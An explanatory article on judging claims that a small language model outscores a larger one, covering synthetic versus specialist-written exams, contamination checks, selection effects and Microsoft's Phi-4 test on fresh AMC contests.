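# Checking benchmark gains against expert-written exams: what it shows when a small AI model outscores a larger one

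## What is being claimed, and the two kinds of test behind it

Language models are programs that generate text, and developers usually state their size in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Bigger models cost more to run and tend to score higher on tests. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 medical questions, and the smaller models scored 8.7 percentage points lower. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a set of tests based on professional computing and security certifications, also found that larger models scored higher, but the gains from extra size diminished, and small models had improved a great deal within a year.

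A developer can try to close the gap between a small model and a larger one in a single field. Usually, a strong model, called the teacher, writes a very large number of questions and answers in that field, and the developer trains a small model, called the base model, on them. The developer then reports that the small model gained many points on a test that a language model wrote, and that it beat a much larger model on an exam that human specialists wrote to assess people. The second result matters in practice because, as Nananukul and Kejriwal note, a small model can run on hardware a hospital already owns, so patient records need not leave the building.

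Small AI models sometimes match or outscore larger ones on benchmarks, but it is hard to say why. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) reported in *AstroMLab 3* that their 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.9% on a benchmark of astronomical knowledge, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) reported in *MedPsy* that a 4-billion-parameter medical model matched Google's medical model MedGemma 27B, released in May 2025, across seven medical question sets. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who did not develop MedGemma 27B, found that it outscored two larger general-purpose models, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, released in April 2025) and Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters, released in December 2025).

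### How a language model writes a test

A synthetic benchmark is a test whose questions and answer key come mostly from a language model, usually working from source documents. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, describe a typical pipeline. They split a document, such as a textbook, into its sections. A language model reads each section and lists topics that would make difficult questions for an expert. For each topic, the same model writes a question, the correct answer and a justification. The justification is not included in the test and is only there to make a wrong key less likely. One of their sample questions asks in which year French ships successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758 as the options. The answer is in a single sentence of the source passage, which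 is about the war between Britain and France in North America.

Majurski and Matuszek relied mostly on another model for quality control, using it to score every answer from 1 to 10 against the source text. Question-writing models of reasonable size scored above 9.5, and smaller ones did noticeably worse. Humans checked only a random sample.

Training questions are made in nearly the same way. De Haan and colleagues generated over 11 million question-answer pairs from astronomy papers. A model then rated each pair for correctness, for whether it made sense on its own, for relevance and for overall quality, and the team kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect marks on all four. Vitabile and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to write four multiple-choice questions per health document for part of their data, and a 235-billion-parameter teacher wrote all the worked answers that their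 small model learned to imitate. Their corpus had about 10 million rows.

### How specialists write an exam

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialist physicians in the United States. Its *Exam Development Process* describes a procedure that begins with a blueprint, a table that sets the share of questions for each topic. ABIM's January 2026 *Nephrology Blueprint*, for the kidney-medicine exam, allots 22% of the questions to chronic kidney disease, 15% to acute kidney injury and intensive care, and 4% to kidney stones and disorders of calcium, phosphorus and magnesium combined. For the recertification exam in the same field, ABIM asked physicians to rate how frequent and how important each topic was, then compared their ratings with the conditions that certified nephrologists see in patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

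Practising, certified physicians then write the questions. A basic rule in the National Board of Medical Examiners' *Test-Item Writing* is that a question should test the application of knowledge, not the recall of an isolated fact. Most questions on the kidney exam are therefore vignette questions, which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. The Louisbourg question instead tests the recall of an isolated fact.

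Editors and a separate committee of physicians review every question and check, among other things, that it has exactly one correct answer. Questions that pass this review first appear unscored on a real exam. The kidney exam has up to 240 questions, of which about 40 are unscored, and examinees cannot tell which. ABIM adds a question to the scored pool only if examinees' answers to it meet statistical criteria. Software assembles each version of the exam to match the blueprint and a common level of difficulty. ABIM then adjusts the scores so that examinees of equal ability get the same score whichever version they take, a step its *What's in a Score?* calls equating. A panel of physicians sets the passing mark. After the exam, ABIM reviews questions that have odd statistics or drew complaints from examinees, and drops any whose keyed answer is out of date.

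Unlike a synthetic benchmark, the ABIM exam scores only questions that people have already answered, and its mix of topics follows medical practice. A synthetic benchmark takes its mix from the source documents, so a textbook with a long chapter on kidney stones produces many questions on kidney stones.

Official exams differ, though, in how new their questions are. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter model on a US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators. Of the fifty questions on each exam paper, forty came straight from a public question bank, five were modified bank questions, and only five were new.

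### Why the developer's own test is not enough

If one pipeline writes both the training questions and the test questions, a high score may reflect little more than familiarity with the patterns in that pipeline's questions. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small engineering model that was tested only on a held-out part of the same synthetic data. The paper warns that such a test may overstate how useful the model is in practice if engineers phrase their questions differently from the templates.

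Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured a closely related effect. They divided a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, first on a test the model had written and then on a human-made test, and subtracted the second ratio from the first. A positive difference means the model did better, relative to the reference models, on its own test than on the human-made one. Across seven models, the difference averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 10% and 6% of the average reference score.

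Yuan and colleagues then split the effect into three sources. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, the choice of topics for 18% and 11%, and the style of the wording for 15% and 9%. Wrong keys have the largest effect because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when answering, so its wrong answer is marked correct.

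The same bias appears in machine translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models each write texts for translation and grade the results. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first, even though the instructions for writing the texts demanded variety. The bias was smaller when a model only wrote the texts and an independent metric graded the results.

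Both experiments concern the model that wrote the test, but the small model in the usual claim was trained on that model's answers. Applying the results to the small model is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A small model trained on millions of a teacher model's answers will pick up some of the teacher's errors and phrasing. If the same teacher wrote the test's answer key, the small model gains marks that a large model from another company does not.

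Synthetic benchmarks are still useful. Majurski and Matuszek found that their synthetic tests ranked models in nearly the same order as human-written questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison, using 281 test items extracted by hand from a deep learning textbook. It treated these items as the ground truth because they were independent of any language model. A test written by Anthropic's Claude correlated with them at 0.91. But good agreement across a whole set of models does not show that a test is reliable for one model whose training questions share a source with it. To evaluate that model, the developer needs an exam from a different source.

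### The claim in full, and its rivals

The standard claim is that a small model, trained on a particular set of data, beats a large model on an exam. Published versions often fit this claim loosely. In the astronomy case, the small model only matched the large one, and the test's makers generated its questions from review articles rather than using an exam written for people. De Haan and colleagues rightly kept those articles out of the training data. In the medical case, the small model again matched the large one, and its training data included questions from the training portions of public medical question sets. Two of those sets, MedQA and MedMCQA, also supplied part of the test.

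One model can outscore another on a multiple-choice exam for several reasons. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can reach the correct option by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the choices, or remembering the question, and that the score is the same each time. When two models are compared on the same exam, there are five possible explanations.

The developer hopes A outscored B because A learned some medicine or physics from S that B lacks, or learned to use such knowledge better.

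Another is skill at the question format. Training on millions of multiple-choice questions also gives a model practice at answering them. De Haan and colleagues raised their astronomy model's benchmark score by blending it with Meta's general-purpose instruction-following model. To check whether the blend had added any astronomy knowledge, they trained another copy of the unblended model on unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same answer format, and it reached almost the same score. The gain from blending was therefore skill at answering, and the model had learned the astronomy earlier. Format can also matter a great deal in medicine. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medically specialised models lost the most.

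The third possibility is contamination, the presence of exam questions or close rewordings of them in a model's training data. The fourth is unequal test conditions. Hwang and colleagues' best setup combined training with a search tool that fetched passages from engineering handbooks, and it raised the model's score from 51.94% to 79.77%. They made no claim against a larger model, but if they had compared this setup with a large model that had no handbooks, the two scores would not have measured the same thing. The last possibility is chance, since a few lucky answers can produce a lead on an exam of a few hundred questions.

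These explanations can also combine. A five-point lead might come partly from knowledge and partly from format, with some luck, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from the testing of traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe "medical reasoning" in a language model either.

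*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well language model benchmarks hold up in this respect. The review started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each article, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks it used, how it was scored and what conclusions were drawn.

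Almost every article had a weakness somewhere. About 78% defined the ability under test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources, and 31% used questions generated by language models. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 articles that two people coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The lack of statistical testing is the most damaging weakness for claims about small models, since those claims rest almost entirely on comparing two scores.

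Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts:

- define the ability in question;
- measure that ability and nothing else, including skill at the answer format;
- choose questions that represent the whole task;
- acknowledge the limits of reused material;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models with statistical methods;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

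They wrote it for people who build benchmarks, but it works equally well for judging a win on someone else's exam. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more cautious about reading its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. The same caution applies to reading a win on a kidney exam as evidence that a model is good at kidney medicine, not just at answering exam questions about kidney disease.

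### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic questions about kidney medicine, then tests it on a synthetic benchmark made by the same pipeline as the training questions and on a 200-question exam written by specialists. The exam's length is realistic, since the American Board of Internal Medicine's kidney exam has about 200 scored questions.

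| | Synthetic benchmark | Specialist exam (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 62% (124 correct) |
| Trained model | 82% | 78% (156 correct) |
| Large model | 70% | 73% (146 correct) |

The developer announces, correctly, that a small model has beaten a large one on a specialist exam. Training raised the small model's score by 27 points on the synthetic benchmark and 16 on the exam. It now leads the large model by 12 points on the benchmark and by 5 points, or ten questions, on the exam. The base model and the large model both score higher on the exam than on the benchmark. Only the model trained on synthetic questions scores lower on the exam.

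The order of the checks matters because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. The first check is whether the exam questions could have been in the small model's training data. If they could, no statistical test will make the result reliable. The second check compares the 27-point gain with the 16-point gain, and the third looks at the style of the questions, which may suit one model more than the other. If the developer quotes a passing mark or a percentile, the next check is what that figure means for an examinee that is not a person. The check after that is whether the two models were tested under matching conditions. It is worth calculating whether a lead of ten questions out of 200 is more than luck only after these checks, and even a lead that is more than luck doesn't show how much the model can do outside the exam.

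## Choosing an exam the small model could not have trained for

An exam shows what a small model has learned only if the model has not been exposed to the questions. The surest way to avoid exposure is to use an exam that first appeared after the developers of every model in the comparison had finished collecting training data. Many published comparisons use older exams, so readers must consider whether information about the questions could have reached the small model. This can happen in five ways: through copied questions, reworded questions, the teacher model, a question bank that feeds both the exam and the training data, or the developer's choice of which version of the model to publish.

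The large model may also have trained on an old exam, which would make the small model's lead look smaller than it is. But nobody can assume that the two effects cancel, because the companies that build the largest models seldom disclose their training data.

### Copied questions

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that benchmark questions often end up on forums, in blog posts and in teaching material. Developers collect training text from all of these. A developer can look for copies by searching the training data for runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams, that also occur in the exam.

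Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, published the matching algorithm they used for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data. It compares each training text with the questions in 20 benchmarks, including the medical set MedQA:

1. List the 13-word runs that are too common to mean anything, such as a standard row of answer options ("a i only b ii only c iii only..."), and ignore them from then on.
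2. Break the training text into 13-word runs. If any of the remaining runs also occurs in a benchmark, mark the text as contaminated and stop.
3. If none does, break the text into 7-word runs and count how many it shares with each benchmark question.
4. Divide each count by the number of 7-word runs in the training text or in the benchmark question, whichever has fewer. Keep the highest ratio.
5. Compare that ratio with two thresholds. Text that reaches the upper one is contaminated, text between the two is partly contaminated, and the rest is clean.

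The published algorithm doesn't give values for the thresholds, so an outsider can repeat the first four steps but not the fifth.

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle about a rowing boat. The training text, from a public collection of 200,000 mathematical word problems, asks how many oarsmen are in the boat if replacing a 53 kg crew member with a 71 kg man raises the average weight by 1.8 kg. A question in AGIEval, a benchmark built from human exams, has the same replacement and rise in average weight, but it gives the number of oarsmen as ten and asks for the new man's weight.

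Both texts contain the 13 words "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new", so the second step detects the match. They also share 15 runs of seven words, for a ratio of 0.39. The two questions ask for different things, but the match matters because the training question states the answer to the exam question, which is 53 + 10 × 1.8 = 71 kg. A model that had memorised the training text could pick 71 from the options without doing any arithmetic.

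A developer who finds such matches before training can delete them from the training data. After training, the remedy is to drop the affected exam questions and score both models again. Suppose a search matched 18 of the 200 questions in the kidney exam to the small model's training data, and the small model had answered 17 of them correctly and the large model 12. On the other 182 questions, the small model would have 139 right (76.4%) and the large model 134 (73.6%), so the lead would fall from 5 points to 2.7. The small model would also have done far better on the matched questions than on the rest, while the large model would not, which would itself suggest that the matches had helped the small model.

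A match between an exam question and the training data proves only that the model could have learned the answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise an exam question without that changing its answer. This is a reason to rescore the exam without the matched questions rather than discard it.

### Reworded questions

Here is the boat puzzle reworded: "A heavier man took over the seat of a 53 kg rower in a crew of ten. Their mean weight rose by 1.8 kg. How heavy is he?" This version shares no run of seven words with the exam question, so the Phi-4 algorithm would pass it as clean, even though the numbers, method and answer are the same. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of matching doesn't catch rephrased questions.

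The gap matters more for synthetic training data than for ordinary web text, because a teacher model does a lot of rewording. If a source web page discusses an old exam question, the teacher may turn the page into a new exercise with the same content in different words. A developer should therefore run the overlap check on the source documents before the teacher rewrites them, as well as on the finished questions. Both checks together can still miss leaked material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can point to an answer after a developer has deleted every copy of the question.

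Training on reworded benchmark questions raises scores. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o wrote three rewordings of each benchmark question, and the researchers kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. Models trained on these rewordings scored higher on the original questions.

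*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for the same problem in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Reworded benchmark questions were widespread, even though the Olmo team had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, raised accuracy on that benchmark by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of these duplicates also improved accuracy on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set. Deleting the matched questions from an exam may therefore not remove the whole advantage.

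To find rewordings, developers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of compact models, describes one such check. For the large body of text used in the first stage of training, the developers looked for matching five-word runs, gave rare runs more weight, and compared answers as well as questions. For the smaller set of instructions used later, they compared the embedding of each instruction with those of the benchmark questions. They counted a close pair as contamination only if both the meaning and what was asked for were the same, so independently written questions on a similar subject did not count.

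Researchers disagree about that last rule. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) built four kinds of contaminated synthetic data to test detectors. The first contained exact benchmark questions, and the second rewordings of them. The third had questions on neighbouring topics, such as the same type of mathematical problem, and the fourth had questions that a model wrote after seeing samples of benchmark-style reasoning. *IronLLM*'s rule would exclude most of the third kind.

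The narrower rule, which counts training questions as contaminated only if the exam was used to write them, is better for judging a specialist model. A kidney model is trained on questions about kidney disease, and if sharing a subject with the exam counted as contamination, no specialist model could pass the check. Under the narrower rule, a developer who shows the teacher model ten real exam questions and asks for a million more like them has contaminated the data, even if none of the million resembles a particular exam question.

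### When the training data is secret

Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. One method, which *Excess Separability* describes as the most statistically careful, uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen an exam file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence that the file was in the training data. The method cannot detect reworded questions, or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

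Other methods measure the probability a model assigns to the text of each question, on the theory that familiar text gets a higher probability. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic tests in which this signal was often weak for modern models. According to *LogitTrace* (2025), such signals often help when the contaminated text closely matches the question's wording, but they are fragile when the text has been reworded or translated.

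*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* proposes CoDeC, a detector that also responds to material related to the training data. It gives scores near 100% for data that was in the training set, but some datasets outside it score as high as 60%. A specialist kidney model has been trained on a lot of text that resembles a kidney exam, so a middling score could mean either contamination or training on related text.

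A simpler test is to reword the exam and see whether the score drops, but a drop is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a rewording, but in many other cases they do the reverse, which contamination can't explain. Anyone using this test should count changes in both directions and compare them with those in a model that could not have seen the exam.

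A control exam is more informative. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If the model improves on the main exam but not on the control, that suggests it learned something specific to the main exam. A gain on both is encouraging but doesn't rule out training on duplicates of exam questions. When the researchers trained a model on duplicates of problems from MBPP, a programming benchmark, its score also rose on HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

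### Contamination through the teacher

The teacher is usually a large commercial model that may well have been trained on old public exams. If it copies or rewords one of those exam questions when asked for a new one, the searches described above have some chance of finding the match.

Knowledge of an exam can also pass from teacher to student when the student's training data doesn't overlap with the exam at all. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a teacher on a benchmark and then a student on the teacher's output. The benchmark knowledge could reach the student even when that output was unrelated to the benchmark, and even when it was meaningless sequences of numbers. No search of the student's training data for benchmark material would find anything. The paper builds on work by Mansurov and colleagues (2025), who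 showed that a teacher trained on benchmark data can pass on its advantage through the text it generates.

These teachers were deliberately trained on the benchmark, so the experiments show that a small model's score can be raised this way, but not that this explains much of any real small model's score. One exam is a tiny part of an ordinary teacher's training data. Still, an outsider has almost no way to detect the effect, though one possible sign is a teacher that does much better on the old exam than on a new one of equal difficulty.

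The only real protection is to use an exam written after the teacher wrote its last training question, because the teacher cannot pass on an exam that did not yet exist. This cutoff may be much later than the date of the source documents.

### Shared question banks

Training data and an exam can also come from the same pool of questions without sharing any. For example, Vitabile and colleagues' medical model was trained and tested on different portions of the same public sets. This is normal practice in machine learning, and it properly measures how well a model learned that kind of question. But the two portions share authors, favourite topics, habits of wording and sometimes near-duplicate questions. The Olmo 3 study's finding about questions with no duplicate in the training set suggests that such similarities can raise scores noticeably.

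Licensing exams can have the same problem. A model trained on the public question bank for the reactor operators' exam would have seen most of the questions on even a recent exam. In mathematics, Abdin and colleagues note that variants of some test sets circulate on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. They also note that benchmarks such as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, often take their questions from the web, where developers also find training data.

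A reader should use the documentation of the exam and the dataset to trace both to their original publishers, because this reveals a shared question bank more readily than a text search. The developer can then separate training and test questions by publisher or year instead of at random, or score only the new questions. Scoring only new questions can require many exam papers. With five new questions on each reactor exam, collecting 100 would take 20 papers.

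### Choosing the model by its exam score

The last route is through model selection rather than training data. Developers produce many versions of a model, with different data mixtures and settings. If they score every version on the exam and publish the top scorer, they have partly selected for luck.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of the kidney model, each of which would get 75% of all possible kidney questions right. On a given set of 200 questions, a version's score will typically be about 3 points away from 75%. If the ten versions made their mistakes independently, the best score would average almost 80%. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the best would average a little over 77%. That still adds more than 2 points to a lead of 5, because the large model is scored only once and its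 score isn't raised in the same way.

Keeping exam questions secret doesn't stop developers from tuning a model to them. Abdin and colleagues wrote an internal benchmark, PhiBench, and made sure its questions were not in Phi-4's first-stage training data. They then used it to choose data mixtures and settings. PhiBench was free of copied questions, but it was no longer an independent test of the finished model. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the final version on one set of questions and scoring it once on another. Readers have reason to ask how many versions were tested on the exam if a report omits the number.

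### The Phi-4 test of December 2024

Before Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, some researchers had found signs of overfitting in earlier Phi models, meaning that the models were too closely fitted to certain benchmarks, according to *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size*. Abdin and colleagues responded by testing Phi-4 on new exams, the November 2024 papers of the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Over 150,000 students take these American mathematics contests each year as the first step towards the country's Mathematical Olympiad.

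There were four papers (10A, 10B, 12A and 12B) of 25 multiple-choice questions each. Some questions appeared on both an AMC 10 and an AMC 12 paper, so there were 78 different questions. The papers became available on or after 6 November 2024. By then the team had collected all of Phi-4's training data and, according to the report, other companies had published the models it was compared with.

The team scored the models by the contest's rules. A correct answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0, for a maximum of 150. In the instructions, the team explained the scoring and told the model to work step by step and put a letter or the word "blank" in a box at the end. They ran each model on the exams repeatedly, using a setting that lets its answers vary, and averaged the results.

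Phi-4 scored 91.8. McKay's *Phi-4* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, first released in February 2024, scored 89.8. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4, A Small AI Model With Big Math Skills* reports that Phi-4 also beat GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. GPT-4o was one of Phi-4's teachers, so Phi-4 had outscored a model it learned from on questions that neither had seen.

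The result depends on which models are compared. A review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Phi-4 Technical Report*, notes that Phi-4 came first only among models that do not write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Models that write out such chains, such as OpenAI's o1, scored above 120. Abdin and colleagues report 124.5 for one of them, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, but leave it out of the main comparison because it costs about ten times as much to run. QwQ also came out in late November 2024, after the contests, so unlike Phi-4, it could have trained on the problems.

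Abdin and colleagues report that every model, including Phi-4, often failed to box its answer as instructed. They therefore had GPT-4o extract the final choice from each solution, and they accepted correct solutions that were badly formatted. The same rule applied to every model, but it most helped those that were worst at following the format, and the report lists strict formatting among Phi-4's weaknesses. GPT-4o was also one of the models being compared and a teacher model for Phi-4.

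The number of runs is unclear. The caption to the chart of scores gives 100, but the appendix describes 10 answers per question from each model. If the runs are independent, the random error in an average of 10 is about three times that in an average of 100, which matters when two models' scores are 2 points apart.

The team also scored three candidate versions of Phi-4 on the contests, and all three averaged above 89. It chose the final version on other grounds, after seeing the other two versions' scores but before seeing the chosen one's, which is a much milder form of selection than picking the top scorer. But Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.8, so a candidate that scored just above 89 would have lost to it. Phi-4's 2-point lead is also only a third of one correct answer per 25-question paper. In *Introducing Phi-4*, Ece Kamar (2024) named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the example of a much larger model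 that Phi-4 had beaten, but that was the narrowest of the three known wins and the most easily reversed.

Given the dates, Phi-4 could not have trained on these questions, on rewordings of them, or on the output of a teacher model that had seen them, unless the contest's writers had reused an old problem. That is stronger evidence than any overlap check can provide. Abdin and colleagues also take the result as a sign that Phi-4's high score on MATH, an older public benchmark of competition problems, did not come from contamination. This is reasonable in part, because a model that had only memorised MATH would have done badly on the new contests. But a model that is good at competition mathematics can still gain a few points on MATH from questions it has seen.

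The test doesn't show how much of Phi-4's score came from practice on the same type of question. Past AMC papers are online, and the team had collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from public websites and other sources. Students prepare in the same way, and this isn't considered cheating, but the score may reflect skill at this style of contest more than at mathematics in general. Graphcore Research found the claim that Phi-4 surpasses its teacher "less convincing" for a similar reason: the large share of questions and answers in its training might favour it on question-and-answer tests.

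The win also does not show that synthetic questions were responsible, because Phi-4 was trained on plenty of both synthetic questions and questions written by people. Abdin and colleagues trained comparison models on different data and found that the questions written by people were substantially more effective.

### Later fresh contests

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reported a second test within months, in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*. They trained Phi-4 further on over 1.4 million questions, with long worked answers by OpenAI's o3-mini. They then tested the new model on AIME 2025, the next contest on the same Olympiad track, which appeared after they had finalised the training data. The model, still with 14 billion parameters, did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, and scored more than 50 percentage points higher than Phi-4.

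Because AIME is short, two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points. The team therefore ran its AIME 2025 tests 50 to 64 times to get a more precise average.

These results make it hard to dismiss every small model's success as contamination. In both cases, a 14-billion-parameter model kept up with much larger ones on questions it could not have seen. But both models came from Microsoft and both exams were mathematics contests, which require a lot of reasoning but few facts. A kidney exam requires many more facts, and success at AIME is weak evidence that a small model can store them.

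### Which exam to choose

A fresh exam is the best choice because anyone can compare its publication date with the dates of the training data and, once it is out, read the questions and repeat the test. Evaluators still need to check that the questions are new, not drawn from an old bank, and to score only the final model. Later models may have trained on the same exam, so the November 2024 contests were fresh for Phi-4 but would not be for a model trained in 2026.

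The next best choice is a private exam, which specialists write for the purpose and never publish. It protects against copies just as well as a fresh exam does, and it can be reused if the questions stay secret. It ranks lower because readers have to trust whoever holds it. A developer that holds the exam can end up using it to choose between versions of a model, as happened with PhiBench. It is better for an outside body to hold the questions and score each model once. Testing a large commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so the outside body also needs an assurance that the company will not train on them.

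An old exam that was never published, such as a medical board's retired questions, is less safe. Examinees remember questions and discuss them online, and test preparation companies write imitations. The teacher model may have been trained on both. A developer can search the training data for the original questions, but has no list of all the imitations. In medicine, retired questions may still make the best exam available, because boards guard their current ones closely.

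Public exams are the last choice. If the small model outscores the large one on a public exam, the result is provisional until the developer has searched the training data for copies and rewordings, traced the question banks and reported a control exam. Even then, the small model could have picked up the questions through its teacher model. A loss is more informative, because having seen the questions cannot explain why the small model scored below the large one.

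From here on, we assume that the kidney exam in the running example is fresh. Its 200 questions are new, and they appeared after the teacher wrote its last training question and the large model's developer finished collecting data. The small model's developer also chose the model's final version before scoring it on the exam.

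## Checking whether gains on the synthetic benchmark carry over to the exam

Developers who quote a synthetic benchmark usually rely on evidence that it ranks models in much the same order as human-written tests do. This evidence does not show whether training that raises a model's benchmark score also raises its exam score, because two tests can rank a group of models almost identically even when a gain on one brings little gain on the other.

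Researchers measure agreement between tests with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with the models' ranks, so it compares only their order. Neither depends on how high the scores are overall, so both would still be 1 if every model scored exactly 20 points lower on the benchmark than on the exam.

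### Agreement across models

*YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that writes tests from documents. To check it, the developers tried to imitate the MMLU questions for seven subjects, including astronomy and anatomy. They gave the tool a few Wikipedia pages on each subject, and it wrote new multiple-choice questions for less than $2 per subject. They then compared eight models' scores on the new questions with their scores on the originals.

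Eight models and seven subjects make 56 pairs of scores, and across these r was only 0.38. When the developers averaged each model's scores over all the subjects, r rose to 0.96 and the models came in exactly the same order on both tests. (The paper reports seven averages, although it describes eight models.)

Averaging over seven subjects raises the correlation because differences specific to one subject largely even out, leaving each model's general strength, which affects both tests. For example, a model may be unusually strong in anatomy, or a few Wikipedia pages may leave out most of what the original anatomy questions cover.

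A kidney exam covers one subject, so the lower figure is more relevant. An r of 0.38 means scores on one test account for only about 15% of the variation in scores on the other (0.38 squared). That figure may understate the relationship because it mixes subjects. If the tool wrote hard anatomy questions and easy astronomy questions, r would fall even if both tests ranked the models in the same order within each subject. A developer interested in kidney medicine should calculate the correlation across many models using only questions from that field.

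Majurski and Matuszek found a similar but smaller gap. They calculated their rank correlation of 0.91 from models' averages over a dozen question sets. For individual combinations of model and question set, the Pearson correlation was 0.74. When open-ended questions replaced multiple-choice ones, the rank correlation fell to 0.61.

Their results also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. The correlation (r) was 0.82 with questions by Llama 4 Maverick but only 0.28 with questions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini tended to write long questions with so much detail that they became easy, and every model scored close to 100%. The rank correlation for this test was still 0.75, so a fairly high rank correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark separates models well.

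Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the source text, and it had added wrong options. This might help explain why the questions it wrote itself agreed best with them, although the results changed little when other models did the rewording.

Majurski and Matuszek then ran a test closer to a specialist developer's situation. They generated questions from free textbooks in six subjects and compared the results with those from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The textbooks covered the same broad subjects as the exam, but nobody had matched them to its topics. Given that, the agreement was good, with a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a rank correlation of 0.83.

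Agreement can also depend on what the developer is comparing. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems in which a language model answers from passages that a search tool has fetched. Human-written and synthetic tests mostly agreed on which search settings were best, but their rankings of language models differed substantially. The researchers suspect that the synthetic questions were too simple and specific, and that GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have had an advantage. A claim that a small model beats a large one is a comparison between language models, the case in which synthetic tests were a poor guide to the human-written results.

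A synthetic benchmark shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with an exam, because even two human-made tests don't agree perfectly with each other. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic test of how well embedding models classify books, uses the agreement between two such tests as its standard of comparison. Across 24 models, the rankings on two collections of real texts correlated at 0.958. The synthetic test agreed somewhat less with each collection, but the margins of error overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance. A developer of a kidney model could make the same comparison using two kidney exams from different medical boards. If the exams correlate at only 0.8 with each other, a correlation of 0.75 between the benchmark and either exam is a good result.

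### What a high correlation measures

Psychologists look for two patterns when they judge whether a test measures what it should. The test should correlate strongly with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A correlation of 0.9 between a synthetic kidney benchmark and a kidney exam is convergent evidence. But if the benchmark also correlates at 0.9 with a law exam, we learn very little from it about models' knowledge of kidney medicine.

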